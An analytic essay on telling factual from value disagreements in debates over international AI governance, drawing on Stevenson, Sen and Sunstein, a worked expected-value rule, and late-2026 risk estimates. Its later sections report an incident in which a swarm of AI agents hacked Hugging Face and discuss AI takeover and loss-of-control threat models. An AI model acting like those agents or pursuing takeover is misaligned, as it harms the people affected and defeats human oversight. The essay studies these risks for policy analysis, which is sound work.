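# Facts and Values in Disagreements over Global AI Governance

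## The dispute and the kinds of disagreement in it

The global governance of AI means the rules, agreements and institutions through which states manage advanced AI together, or might one day. Few of these exist yet. An international AI regime is any standing arrangement between states that constrains or oversees advanced AI, from an agreement between two governments to warn each other about accidents to a worldwide halt with inspectors. People who argue over whether such a regime is desirable can differ about facts or about values. A factual disagreement is about what is, will be or would be the case, such as how dangerous the technology is or whether inspectors would catch a state that cheats. A value disagreement is about what matters, how much it matters, or who is entitled to decide. Most real arguments contain both kinds of disagreement, sometimes in the same sentence.

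One such sentence came up on 18 November 2026 at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. His proposal, as described in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models, and would meanwhile make those models more reliable and help to patch critical infrastructure. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said on the same panel that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

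Taken literally, Hodak's claim that enforcement needs surveillance on that scale is factual. One could test it by studying how many data centres can do the largest training runs and how hard they would be to hide. But the claim counts against the pause only if living in such a state would be worse than whatever the pause prevents. The phrase "surveillance state" implies this judgement, since few people use it neutrally. A defender of the pause can reply that much lighter monitoring would be enough, or she can accept the surveillance and say that it is worth accepting to avoid extinction. The second reply is a claim about how much liberty should count, which no study of data centres will settle. Hendrycks's proposal also combines a factual claim with a value judgement. It presupposes that further training is dangerous, and that escaping the danger is worth a longer wait for whatever good the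 next models would do.

### What is on the table

Under the mildest proposals, states would share information. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for serious incidents, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. The two sides also plan to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Proposals for common standards go further. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every leading AI company, including Anthropic, which he heads. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to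 the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones to the extent possible.

A verified slowdown would hold states to limits that other states can check. Under "Plan A" in *AI 2040*, a sequel to the scenario *AI 2027*, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* called the premise absurd. The strictest proposal is an outright ban. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published a Statement on Superintelligence that calls for a prohibition until the public wants superintelligence and scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely. The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, has defended a ban in a debate with the policy analyst Dean Ball, which the podcaster Liron Shapira published.

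Campaigners such as Hendrycks and Tegmark want some kind of halt, as does Senator Bernie Sanders, who backs a superintelligence ban in Congress. According to the newsletter Pekingnology, Sanders also brought American and Chinese scholars together on Capitol Hill to discuss risks that no country can manage alone. The heads of the leading American labs mostly want to slow down without stopping. The Trump administration is willing to talk to Beijing but prefers voluntary measures at home. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a deal with six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump told reporters that month that "whoever wins with AI wins." Xi said at his summit with Trump that AI must stay under human control. The analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)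 nonetheless expected little substantial cooperation soon, because both governments also treat AI as a field of economic and military competition.

People don't seem to sort themselves into these camps by how much they fear AI, or at least not by that alone. Amodei fears AI a great deal but opposes a pause. *Pause For Thought*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a 2023 debate in which every participant thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world, but they disagreed about whether pausing would make things better or worse.

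### Five kinds of premise

To find where two such people part company, one has to take their arguments to pieces. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, who counted the kinds of premise in podcast interviews about AI, treat an opinion as the end of a chain of premises, and sort the premises into five kinds. All five turn up in arguments about governance:

- Present facts, or how things stand now. Amodei rests his case for slowing down partly on the claim that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026.
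- Forecasts, or how things will stand later. Amodei also worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet.
- Causal claims, or what leads to what. Critics of a short pause argue that it would make AI less safe. Chips would go on improving while training stood still, and when the pause ended developers would advance in one giant jump instead of gradually, with less chance to catch mistakes on the way.
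- Definitions, or what a word covers. Writing against Sanders's bill in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objected that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The word was unsteady already. In September, two months before that article, Washington and Beijing had agreed to refer to AI in general as "super intelligence", and on that usage a ban on superintelligence is a ban on AI.
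- Evaluations, or what is good, bad, better or worse. Amodei holds that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. A forecast of who will win the race cannot show that one winner would be worse than another.

Disputes over present facts, forecasts and causal claims are all factual disagreements in the broad sense, but some are easier to settle than others. Anyone with access to the labs' records could check whether progress sped up last summer, while evidence about the effect of a pause that nobody has tried is much harder to get. Definitions and evaluations cause a different problem because speakers leave them unstated far more often than facts and forecasts, as Koçak and colleagues found. Hodak's sentence is an example. Written out in full, his objection would be that a pause needs exhaustive surveillance (causal claim), that exhaustive surveillance is worse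 than the risk of going on (evaluation), and that there should therefore be no pause. The second step probably also includes a forecast of how large the risk is, and the first a definition of how much watching counts as exhaustive.

### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson drew an older and simpler distinction in *Ethics and Language* (1944), between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. Two people disagree in belief when one thinks that something is so and the other thinks that it isn't. Stevenson's examples include doctors who differ over the cause of an illness. Two people disagree in attitude when their wants, preferences or purposes cannot both be satisfied. His example is a pair of friends choosing a restaurant, one of whom wants music with dinner while the other doesn't. They may know all the same things about every restaurant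 in town and still disagree about where to eat.

Two ministers who both want to prevent an AI disaster disagree in belief if they differ over whether inspectors could find a hidden data centre. If they agree about what inspectors could find, but only one is willing to let foreign inspectors in at all, they disagree in attitude, provided the refusal doesn't rest on some other factual disagreement.

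Stevenson thought that a dispute about what ought to be done involves attitudes and nearly always beliefs as well, because what people want depends partly on what they believe about it. A minister who refuses inspectors may believe that they would steal industrial secrets, and might relent if she learned that they couldn't. Evidence can therefore bring attitudes into agreement, though it isn't guaranteed to. Stevenson also noticed that an argument over what to do tends to stop once the parties want the same thing, even when some of their beliefs still differ.

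Stevenson held that moral judgements chiefly express attitudes and do not simply report facts, but one can use his distinction without accepting that theory. Someone who believes in moral truths can say that the second pair of ministers disagree about one of them. Either way, more knowledge of data centres will not settle their disagreement.

### Cruxes

Much of what people argue about makes no difference to what they conclude. A crux is a belief or value that, if changed, would change a person's conclusion about the policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. This belief is a crux for what his company does, but he doesn't say whether losing it would also lead him to support a pause for everybody.

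The 2023 debate offers a contrast. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, argued that safety researchers need advanced models to experiment on, and that the armchair work done before such models existed had led the field into dead ends. She cited Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an example. Daniel Filan objected that Bostrom had got some things right. A long argument followed, which Astral Codex Ten summarized as concluding that the book contained some useful theory and a lot of practical speculation that now looks outdated. If Filan had won outright, Belrose would have had to think better of the book, but she would very likely still have opposed a pause, because researchers might need advanced models just as much as before.

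Koçak and colleagues draw a related distinction between root and derivative divergences. A derivative divergence would disappear if the two speakers resolved the divergence it depends on; a root divergence depends on no other. Root divergences are good places to look for cruxes, but not every root divergence is a crux. Two people can have a root divergence over how fast AI will improve and both favour an incident hotline at either speed. Cruxes are also specific to a proposal. Someone's view of a verified halt could depend on whether enforcing it requires a surveillance state, but that question has no bearing on the hotline.

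Amodei calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Someone who firmly holds both opinions would still oppose a pause if persuaded that it could work, and would still think it impossible if persuaded that it would be good, so only the two opinions together are a crux. This situation seems common, and it may explain why people who lose one point so often move to the next without changing their minds, which can look like bad faith but needn't be.

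### Arguing about different pauses

Some disputes have no crux because the two sides haven't yet disagreed about anything. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, which Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten in 2026, gives a satirical example. A supporter proposes that America negotiate a pause with China that each side could monitor and enforce. The opponent objects that America can't pause unilaterally because China would race ahead. The supporter explains that the pause would be mutual, but the opponent keeps repeating the same objection with growing indignation.

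These two agree about a unilateral pause in both of Stevenson's senses, since both believe it wouldn't work and neither wants it. The opponent has expressed no view on a mutual pause. Their disagreement is definitional, over what the word "pause" covers, so it is too early to ask whether they disagree about facts or values.

Alexander sides with the supporter and wrote both parts, so the dialogue is weak evidence of how real opponents argue. A better opponent might mean that any deal with China would become a unilateral pause once China cheated. That is a serious forecast, but she would have to state it. Alexander does show that the position the opponent attacks is hard to find among prominent advocates. He quotes the group PauseAI, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher David Krueger, who all ask for an international pause. Similar confusion arose in the 2023 debate, where "pause"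 could mean a six-month stop, a stop timed for just before AI becomes dangerous, a stop until a regulator is in place, or a total stop. One participant, David Manheim, wrote afterwards that many opponents were against something different from what supporters had in mind. New terms don't necessarily prevent this confusion. Amodei says that his "pacing" does not mean halting training, while Hendrycks's "pause" would halt the largest runs and leave existing models on sale.

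Before giving up, Alexander's supporter tries to find out what the opponent objects to. The opponent may think China would never agree, which is a forecast. The worry that China would sign and then cheat is also a forecast, and it depends on the causal question of whether monitoring would work. The objection that the benefits of AI are too great to put off is at least partly an evaluation. The opponent may also fear that people would lose the chatbots they use today. This objection again depends on the definition of the pause, because the proposed pause would stop the training of new models but allow existing ones to keep running.

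## How to test whether a disagreement is about facts or values

Alexander's supporter could only guess why the opponent opposed a pause, and even a correct guess might not have been a crux. Writing down how a person's beliefs and values add up to a verdict helps to find her cruxes, and a very simple sum is enough.

### A rule for weighing a regime

Suppose someone is deciding whether a particular AI regime would be better than none. She hopes that it would prevent a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. She also knows that it would cost something, and she worries that whoever runs it would abuse the power and hold on to it. If she multiplies how bad each outcome is by how likely she thinks it is, and adds up the results, she should favour the regime when

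q × d × L > K + s × T

Three of the letters stand for beliefs:

- q is the chance that the regime works, in the sense that states comply and it does what its founders intended.
- d is the amount by which a working regime lowers the probability of catastrophe.
- s is the chance of lasting abuse of power that the regime adds.

The other three stand for weights, all on one scale:

- L is how bad the catastrophe would be.
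- K is the regime's certain costs, mainly the benefits of AI that people would forgo and the freedoms they would lose.
- T is how bad a lasting abuse of power would be.

The rule doesn't include the overall danger of AI. If the chance of catastrophe without a regime is p, the expected harm is p × L without the regime and (p − q × d) × L with it, so p cancels when one is subtracted from the other. p matters only because a regime can't remove more risk than there is. This may be why the participants in the 2023 debate could all fear AI and still disagree about a pause. An opponent who thinks a pause would end in one giant jump has a negative d, and the surer she is that states would comply, the more strongly she should oppose it.

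K combines a factual estimate of how much people would lose with a weight for how much each loss matters, and people who dispute K should separate the two. For example, two people may care equally about a cure for some disease but disagree about how many years a halt would delay it, and that disagreement is factual. K also varies between proposals, from nearly nothing for an incident hotline to a great deal for a worldwide halt. Two people therefore have to fill in the letters for the same proposal, or they will repeat the quarrel over the word "pause".

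There is a case for making numbers explicit, even though few people could defend theirs to the second decimal place. *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge*, an article in Psychological Science, argues that people who don't deal with uncertainty explicitly also fail to separate fact from value, and that this wastes knowledge and causes needless disputes.

### Four people and one proposal

In this invented example, Ann, Bill, Carol and Doug are considering the same regime. They all set L at 100, K at 1 and s at 0.01, so they agree that catastrophe is a hundred times as bad as the certain costs and that the regime adds a one-in-a-hundred chance of lasting abuse. They disagree about q, d and T.

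| Person | q | d | T | q × d × L | K + s × T | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 | 0.10 | 50 | 5 | 1.5 | supports |
| Bill | 0.2 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.2 | 1.5 | opposes |
| Carol | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 5 | 11 | opposes |
| Doug | 0.2 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 11 | opposes |

Ann and Bill have the same values. Ann thinks the regime has a 50% chance of working and that, if it works, it would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Bill thinks it has a 20% chance of working and would then cut the risk by one point. Carol shares all of Ann's beliefs but considers a lasting abuse of power twenty times as bad as Ann does. Doug has Bill's beliefs and Carol's values.

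The swap test recomputes one person's verdict, first with another person's beliefs in place of their own, and then with the other person's values instead. Bill would support the regime if he had Ann's beliefs, so he and Ann disagree about facts. Carol would support it if she had Ann's values, so she and Ann disagree about values. Doug would still oppose it with Ann's beliefs (he would count 5 against 11) or with her values (0.2 against 1.5), so Ann would have to change his mind about both.

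Doug would have a much easier time persuading Ann, because adopting either his beliefs or his values alone would turn her against the regime. The test can give different answers depending on whose verdict one recomputes, so it is worth running in both directions.

Correcting a factual error may not change anyone's position. Suppose Ann proves to Bill that the regime is certain to work, which raises his q from 0.2 to 1. The left side of his sum rises to 1, which is still less than 1.5, so he is right to go on opposing the regime, given his other beliefs, even though he was badly wrong about something important. Accepting Ann's estimate of d would change his mind, because a cut of ten percentage points brings his left side to 2 even if q stays at 0.2. Similarly, proof that inspectors can find every large data centre shouldn't persuade someone who thinks most of the danger comes from small ones.

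A crux needn't be a point of disagreement. Bill would support the regime if he thought catastrophe was more than 750 times as bad as the certain costs, so L is a crux for him. But Ann and Bill both set L at 100, so it doesn't explain their disagreement.

Carol's T is extreme. She thinks a lasting abuse of power would be ten times as bad as the catastrophe, and given her beliefs she would need a T above 400 to oppose the regime. Some people think there are fates worse than extinction, but a real opponent who talks about tyranny probably has a higher s than Carol does. Someone with Ann's values who put s at 0.1 would count 5 for the regime and 6 against it, and would oppose it for factual reasons. She and Carol would both say that the risk of tyranny is too great. Because s and T affect the verdict only through their product, one has to ask for each number separately to tell the two positions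 apart. It is also unclear whether Hodak's remark about an exhaustive surveillance state reflects a high s or a high T.

People in real disputes seldom give numbers, and their claims are often impossible to check. *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981) describes an attempt to make claims easier to check in a dispute over high-voltage power lines in New York State and Minnesota. Mazur, a sociologist, acted as referee between Marino and Becker, who were prominent technical critics of the lines, and four experts who thought the lines harmless. Marino and Becker first claimed that the lines' electric and magnetic fields were likely to cause "biological effects" in people, and that nobody could show such effects to be harmless. Most of the other experts objected that this was too vague to test. In a second list, the critics claimed that people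 exposed for as little as five years to the field of a 765-kilovolt line would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in things such as growth, stress and reaction time. One of the four experts still found this almost impossible to judge, but two found it specific enough to disagree with.

The exchange also cleared up a mistake by Marino and Becker, who had thought that one of the experts considered biological effects from weak fields impossible. The expert told Mazur that he didn't. This removed one point from a dispute that was also about farmers' property rights, nuclear power and whether the utility companies served the public. In an argument about AI, the equivalent of the second list would replace "the regime would probably fail" with something like "within five years a signatory would train a model above the limit without the others noticing".

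### Judgements that survive any change in the facts

The swap test uses only beliefs that somebody in the dispute already holds. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed a more searching test, which is to ask one person at a time whether she would hold a value judgement whatever the facts were. In *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* (1967), he called a judgement basic to a person if "no conceivable revision of factual assumptions" could make her revise it, and non-basic otherwise.

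One of Sen's examples is the judgement that a rise in national income means a better economic situation. One can ask someone who says this whether she would still say it if the poor had become poorer and the rich a lot richer. If she wouldn't, the judgement is non-basic, and another judgement may lie behind it. For example, someone who says that the government shouldn't let the money supply grow faster than output may be relying on a theory about inflation. If the theory turns out to be wrong, she can fall back on the judgement that the government shouldn't do anything that leads to inflation, and one can then ask what facts that depends on. This questioning may eventually reach a basic judgement.

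One can test the judgement "no world body should control AI" by asking a person who holds it to imagine a body that no single state could capture and that its members could dissolve at any time. If she would accept that body, her judgement was non-basic, because it rested on a forecast that a world body would escape control (a high s in the rule). She may then fall back on a deeper judgement, such as that nobody should hold great power over people who can't remove them. Another person might reject even that body because she thinks nations are entitled to govern themselves, whether or not they do it well. One can then ask her to imagine that, without such a body, AI will kill everyone within a year. If she gives way, her judgement about world bodies was also non-basic, though she may care about self-government as much as before. If she still refuses, she has probably come as close to a basic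 judgement as questioning can get.

Carol's opposition to the regime is also non-basic, even though she disagrees with Ann because their values differ. If the added chance of lasting abuse were one in a thousand, Carol would count 5 for the regime and 2 against it, and would support it. The swap test doesn't detect this because neither she nor Ann believes the chance is that low. But negotiators might be able to lower it that far, perhaps by giving the regime narrower powers or an expiry date, so a disagreement about values can end without anyone's values changing.

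Sen was arguing partly against the economist Lionel Robbins, who had written that a disagreement about ends is a case of "thy blood or mine", and that scientific analysis can help only when people disagree about means. Robbins gave the morality of charging interest as an example of a disagreement with no room for argument. Sen asked how anyone could be sure that both sides' judgements about interest were basic. Introspection can't settle this, since nobody has considered every conceivable state of the facts, and someone who has kept a judgement through twenty hypothetical cases may abandon it at the next. Sen concluded that some value judgements can be shown to be non-basic, but that "no value judgment is demonstrably basic". Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, takes this to mean that in any important disagreement about values, it is dangerous to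 assume that facts are irrelevant. Mongin, in *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*, credits the fifth chapter of Sen's 1970 book with opposing a similar dogma among economists, that value judgements are not open to rational discussion.

### Agreement for different reasons

Bill and Carol both oppose the regime, but Bill would support it if he had Carol's beliefs, and Carol would support it if she had Bill's values. Together they accept every premise of Ann's case. An alliance like theirs can last for years if nobody asks its members for their reasons, but a convincing study of how much the regime would reduce the risk could end it by persuading Bill that Carol's beliefs are right.

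Supporters of a policy can differ in the same way. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreements" for cases in which people agree on a result, and on a narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. He thinks that much of the law depends on such agreements. For example, people can vote for the same law protecting endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, care about the stability of ecosystems, or hope that an obscure species will yield a medicine. Sunstein contrasted this with the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who was more interested in people who disagree about particular cases but can agree on abstract principles. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), Sunstein added that when people get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more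 particular.

Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, asked philosophers about the discount rate used in climate economics, which sets how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. As a group, the philosophers strongly supported a rate of 2%, which most economists also back. When the researchers put the experts' views on discounting into a model of the climate and the economy, the results for both disciplines supported policies in line with the United Nations climate targets. But the two groups differed over how the ethics of welfare across generations should enter the analysis. The sample of philosophers was small, with only 29 participants, all with expertise in discounting, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*.

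Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed that people worried about AI's present harms and those worried about its long-term dangers should cooperate on this basis. The summary of their paper in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) gives two conditions under which it makes sense to set a theoretical disagreement aside. The disagreement has to look intractable on the information available, and both sides have to share an urgent practical problem. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could plausibly meet both conditions. One official might want it because she fears that an AI system will escape control, and another because he fears that someone will mistake an accident for an attack. The channel adds practically no chance of lasting abuse, so s in the rule is practically zero and T drops out of the sum. Ann and Carol, who differ only over T, would therefore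 agree about the channel.

Such agreements can break down when the different reasons behind them stop supporting the same policy. A government that accepts inspections to slow down a rival may lose interest once the rival has fallen behind, while a government that fears extinction will want them to continue. People can also agree on a general phrase without agreeing on what it requires, which Sunstein treats as a separate kind of incompletely theorized agreement. American legislators have agreed that regulation should be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety", and have left others to work out what those terms mean. A treaty against "unsafe" training runs would likewise leave its inspectors to decide which runs are unsafe.

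### Limits and unstated reasons

The rule assumes that enough of one good thing can always make up for a bad one, but many people don't think about values this way. Someone may hold that a government must never read everybody's private messages, however many lives it would save. That is a limit on what a regime may do, and no number for K or T represents it properly. An infinite T would rule out any regime that added the slightest chance of lasting abuse, and would require any regime that slightly reduced that chance, whatever other harm that regime did. People who believe in limits rarely mean that. In *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Sen makes related criticisms of standard cost-benefit analysis, including that it assigns no value to rights and doesn't count the intrinsic value of freedom.

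Sen's 1967 essay also distinguishes compulsive from non-compulsive judgements. A judgement is compulsive if the person who makes it accepts a command to act on it whatever the opposing reasons. Other reasons can outweigh a non-compulsive judgement. A basic judgement need not be compulsive, since someone may care about privacy whatever the facts are and still be willing to trade some of it for safety.

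A person with absolute limits can first reject the regimes that cross them, then apply the rule to the rest. Some people also set an absolute limit on the risk of catastrophe, which could rule out having no regime. The swap test remains useful because whether a proposal crosses a limit usually depends at least partly on facts. For example, someone might oppose a halt because she would never accept exhaustive surveillance and believes that a halt requires it. If we swap in the belief that counting chips and inspecting large data centres would be enough, the halt no longer crosses her limit. If she would still oppose it, her limit lies somewhere else or she has a further reason.

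So the rule is not neutral between values, since anyone who uses it has already accepted that different kinds of losses can be added up on one scale. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) argues that every method of policy analysis contains value choices, and that people should be able to see and contest them. The tool it presents scores how strongly AI policies emphasize five aims, including national security and civil rights, and lets users decide how much each aim should count. The rule does fairly well by the paper's standard, since it adds losses explicitly and people who object to this can see where it happens.

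People's stated reasons may also differ from the ones that move them. After Mazur had his list of testable claims, he couldn't get the experts to debate them. Those who considered the lines harmless refused to take part in a "science court", a proposed procedure in which opposing experts argue about the facts before scientifically trained judges. One said that it might give Marino's arguments undeserved credibility, and another worried that an untried procedure might "go wrong". Mazur and colleagues concluded that many technical controversies are mainly about political goals, and that a report on the facts probably wouldn't change the adversaries' positions. Similarly, a government might call verification impossible when it mostly wants to stay ahead. The swap test would then give the right result for an argument that had little to do with the government's decision.

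The rule offers a partial check. If someone gives the same numbers as Ann but opposes the regime, her stated reasons don't support her conclusion, and she must have another reason she hasn't mentioned. One can also ask her in advance what q or d would change her mind, and see whether she keeps to her answer when the evidence arrives. An honest opponent with two objections, like Doug, can name both at the start. These checks will miss a person whose values have influenced her estimates without her noticing.

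Mazur and colleagues still thought it worth settling the facts for the sake of people who hadn't yet taken a side. For example, if a science court found grounds to doubt that fluoridating drinking water was safe, they expected previously uninvolved people to join the opposition in their towns.

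## Disagreement about how dangerous advanced AI is

People who haven't taken a side on an AI regime often start by asking how dangerous AI is, and they are often given a percentage. Percentages from different people are hard to compare because each depends on the outcome, cause and time period it covers, and on what governments and companies do in the meantime.

Paul Christiano's estimates of November 2026 show how one person's views can yield several different figures. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, used to lead AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking for himself. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked him how likely AIs were to take over or disempower humanity within six to twelve months. Christiano put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if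 developers went full speed ahead without precautions that slowed them down. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz 2026) summarized his message as a 50% chance that things end disastrously if the labs press ahead as fast as they can, with no date attached. One could therefore attribute 10%, 33% or 50% to Christiano without contradiction, because the figures differ in the outcome, conditions or period they cover.

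Estimates of how dangerous AI is can depend more on the period they cover than on anything else. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A treaty could take years to negotiate, so someone deciding whether to start needs an estimate of the risk from later models. Some disagreements shrink when forecasts cover a very long period. In 2023, AI sceptics and worried forecasters who worked together gave fairly similar estimates for a broad set of harms over the next thousand years.

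People also have different causes in mind. Someone who is 95% sure that developers will get AI to do what they mean might conclude that the risk is 5%. Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, an interview with Mowshowitz, rejects this arithmetic because obedient superintelligences competing for resources on behalf of different owners could still push people aside. That would make 5% only a minimum. Even that minimum assumes that every failure to control AI ends in catastrophe. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that debates about safety should centre on AI rapidly improving itself. A low estimate of the risk from that one cause therefore doesn't imply that the total risk from AI is low.

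Finally, any overall estimate of the risk from AI includes a forecast of how AI will be governed. Someone may put the risk at 5% because she expects governments to agree on strict limits in time. If an opponent of limits quotes her 5% as proof that they are unnecessary, he ignores the assumption that made the number low. Scenarios can mislead in the same way. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2040*, told Lawfare that the plan in *AI 2040* is deliberately a bit optimistic and assumes the government does what the group recommends.

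### How much of the risk a regime would remove

The case for a regime rests on d, the cut in risk if it works. Suppose two people both put the risk without a regime at 20%. One thinks most of it comes from a few companies racing each other, and expects inspections to lower it to 8%. The other thinks the danger will come from cheap systems that inspectors would never see, and expects the regime to lower it only to 19%. They agree about how dangerous AI is, but d is 12 percentage points for the first person and 1 for the second, so the first has twelve times as much reason to want the regime.

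People with different estimates of the risk can also support the same policy. If one person thinks a regime would reduce the risk from 60% to 50%, and another thinks it would reduce it from 12% to 2%, then d is ten percentage points for both. If they also share the same values and the same views about compliance and abuse, they should reach the same verdict on the regime, even though they disagree about whether AI is more likely than not to end in disaster.

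d needs a date too. A ten-year halt might remove nearly all the risk from new models during those ten years and none of the risk afterwards, if developers then went on exactly as before. It would lower the total risk only if people used the time well, for instance by finding better ways to control AI or by building institutions that outlast the halt. A supporter and an opponent of the halt may agree on every number for the first decade and differ over what happens in the second.

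### The parts of an estimate

An estimate of the danger from AI that improves itself depends on at least four factual questions: when AI will be able to automate AI research, how fast progress will then go, whether the resulting systems will pursue goals nobody wanted, and whether people can recover if they do. If each answer is a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened, multiplying the probabilities gives the risk from this sequence of events.

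People can agree on the product while disagreeing about the probabilities behind it. Suppose Eva is 90% sure that AI will automate AI research within five years, and 80% sure that progress would then be explosive. She thinks there is only a 10% chance that the resulting systems would have unwanted goals, and a 50% chance that people couldn't recover. Fred gives 10% for automation and 90% for unwanted goals, but otherwise agrees with her. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 3.6% for both. But if AI automates AI research next year, Eva's estimate will rise only to 4%, while Fred's will rise to 36%. Evidence that AI reliably does what people want would reassure Fred much more than Eva, provided he still thought automation might happen.

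The evidence on automation improved considerably in late 2026. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR relied on most heavily in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

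Even people who accept the estimate have to decide how to extrapolate from it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Others think the outside world limits how fast AI can progress. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss the idea that systems such as self-driving cars have to fail in real conditions before developers can fix them. This takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. The limit should matter less for AI research, much of which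 happens inside computers, than for what an AI has to learn in the real world.

There is less direct evidence about the goals of AI systems. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra* (2026) presents the break-in as possibly the clearest warning shot we will ever get. It is good evidence that developers can't yet keep agents from doing harmful things nobody asked for, but weaker evidence that far more capable systems would try to take power. The good behavior of today's chatbots is weak evidence that such systems wouldn't, because how a system behaves when it has no chance of taking over tells us little about what it would do if it had one. According to Patel's summary of the November interview, Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

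To recover from a failure, people would have to notice it and be able to stop, and Christiano doubts both. He thinks risk assessment and governance are probably too immature to detect when things start to go wrong. He also worries that if a company built very powerful AI and held it back for safety, someone would leak or steal it or the techniques behind it. If nearly all of next year's danger comes through superintelligence, his estimates of a takeover risk above 10% and a one-in-three chance of superintelligence imply a chance of takeover above 30% once it exists. Someone who accepted his one-in-three estimate but was more optimistic about control or recovery could reach a much lower total risk.

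### Erdil and Kokotajlo

On 27 November 2026 Patel published a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying he thinks that unless people substantially slow the AI companies down, they will probably lose control to misaligned AIs, not that everyone will probably be dead in a couple of years. Patel knows the subject well, but his summary replaced loss of control with death and left out the condition.

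*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the main disagreement was about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI research, the resulting better AI improves it further, and so on. Erdil put the chance of one in the next three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil traced the difference to the "software-only singularity", the hypothesis that this loop could run for a long time on a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data, and produce something like ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in it. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and expects progress to accelerate a lot afterwards. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They also disagreed about how well AIs would treat people if they vastly outnumbered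 and outthought them, and about how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice.

Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much the two agreed. Neither thought the gap between their probabilities was huge, and both said even the lower one means a sensible plan is needed. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonizing China if a good outcome is likely to require a global treaty.

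Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether to pause AI development now. Erdil thinks it is too early, and the episode's subtitle gives a reason: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Kokotajlo co-wrote the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which calls it incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

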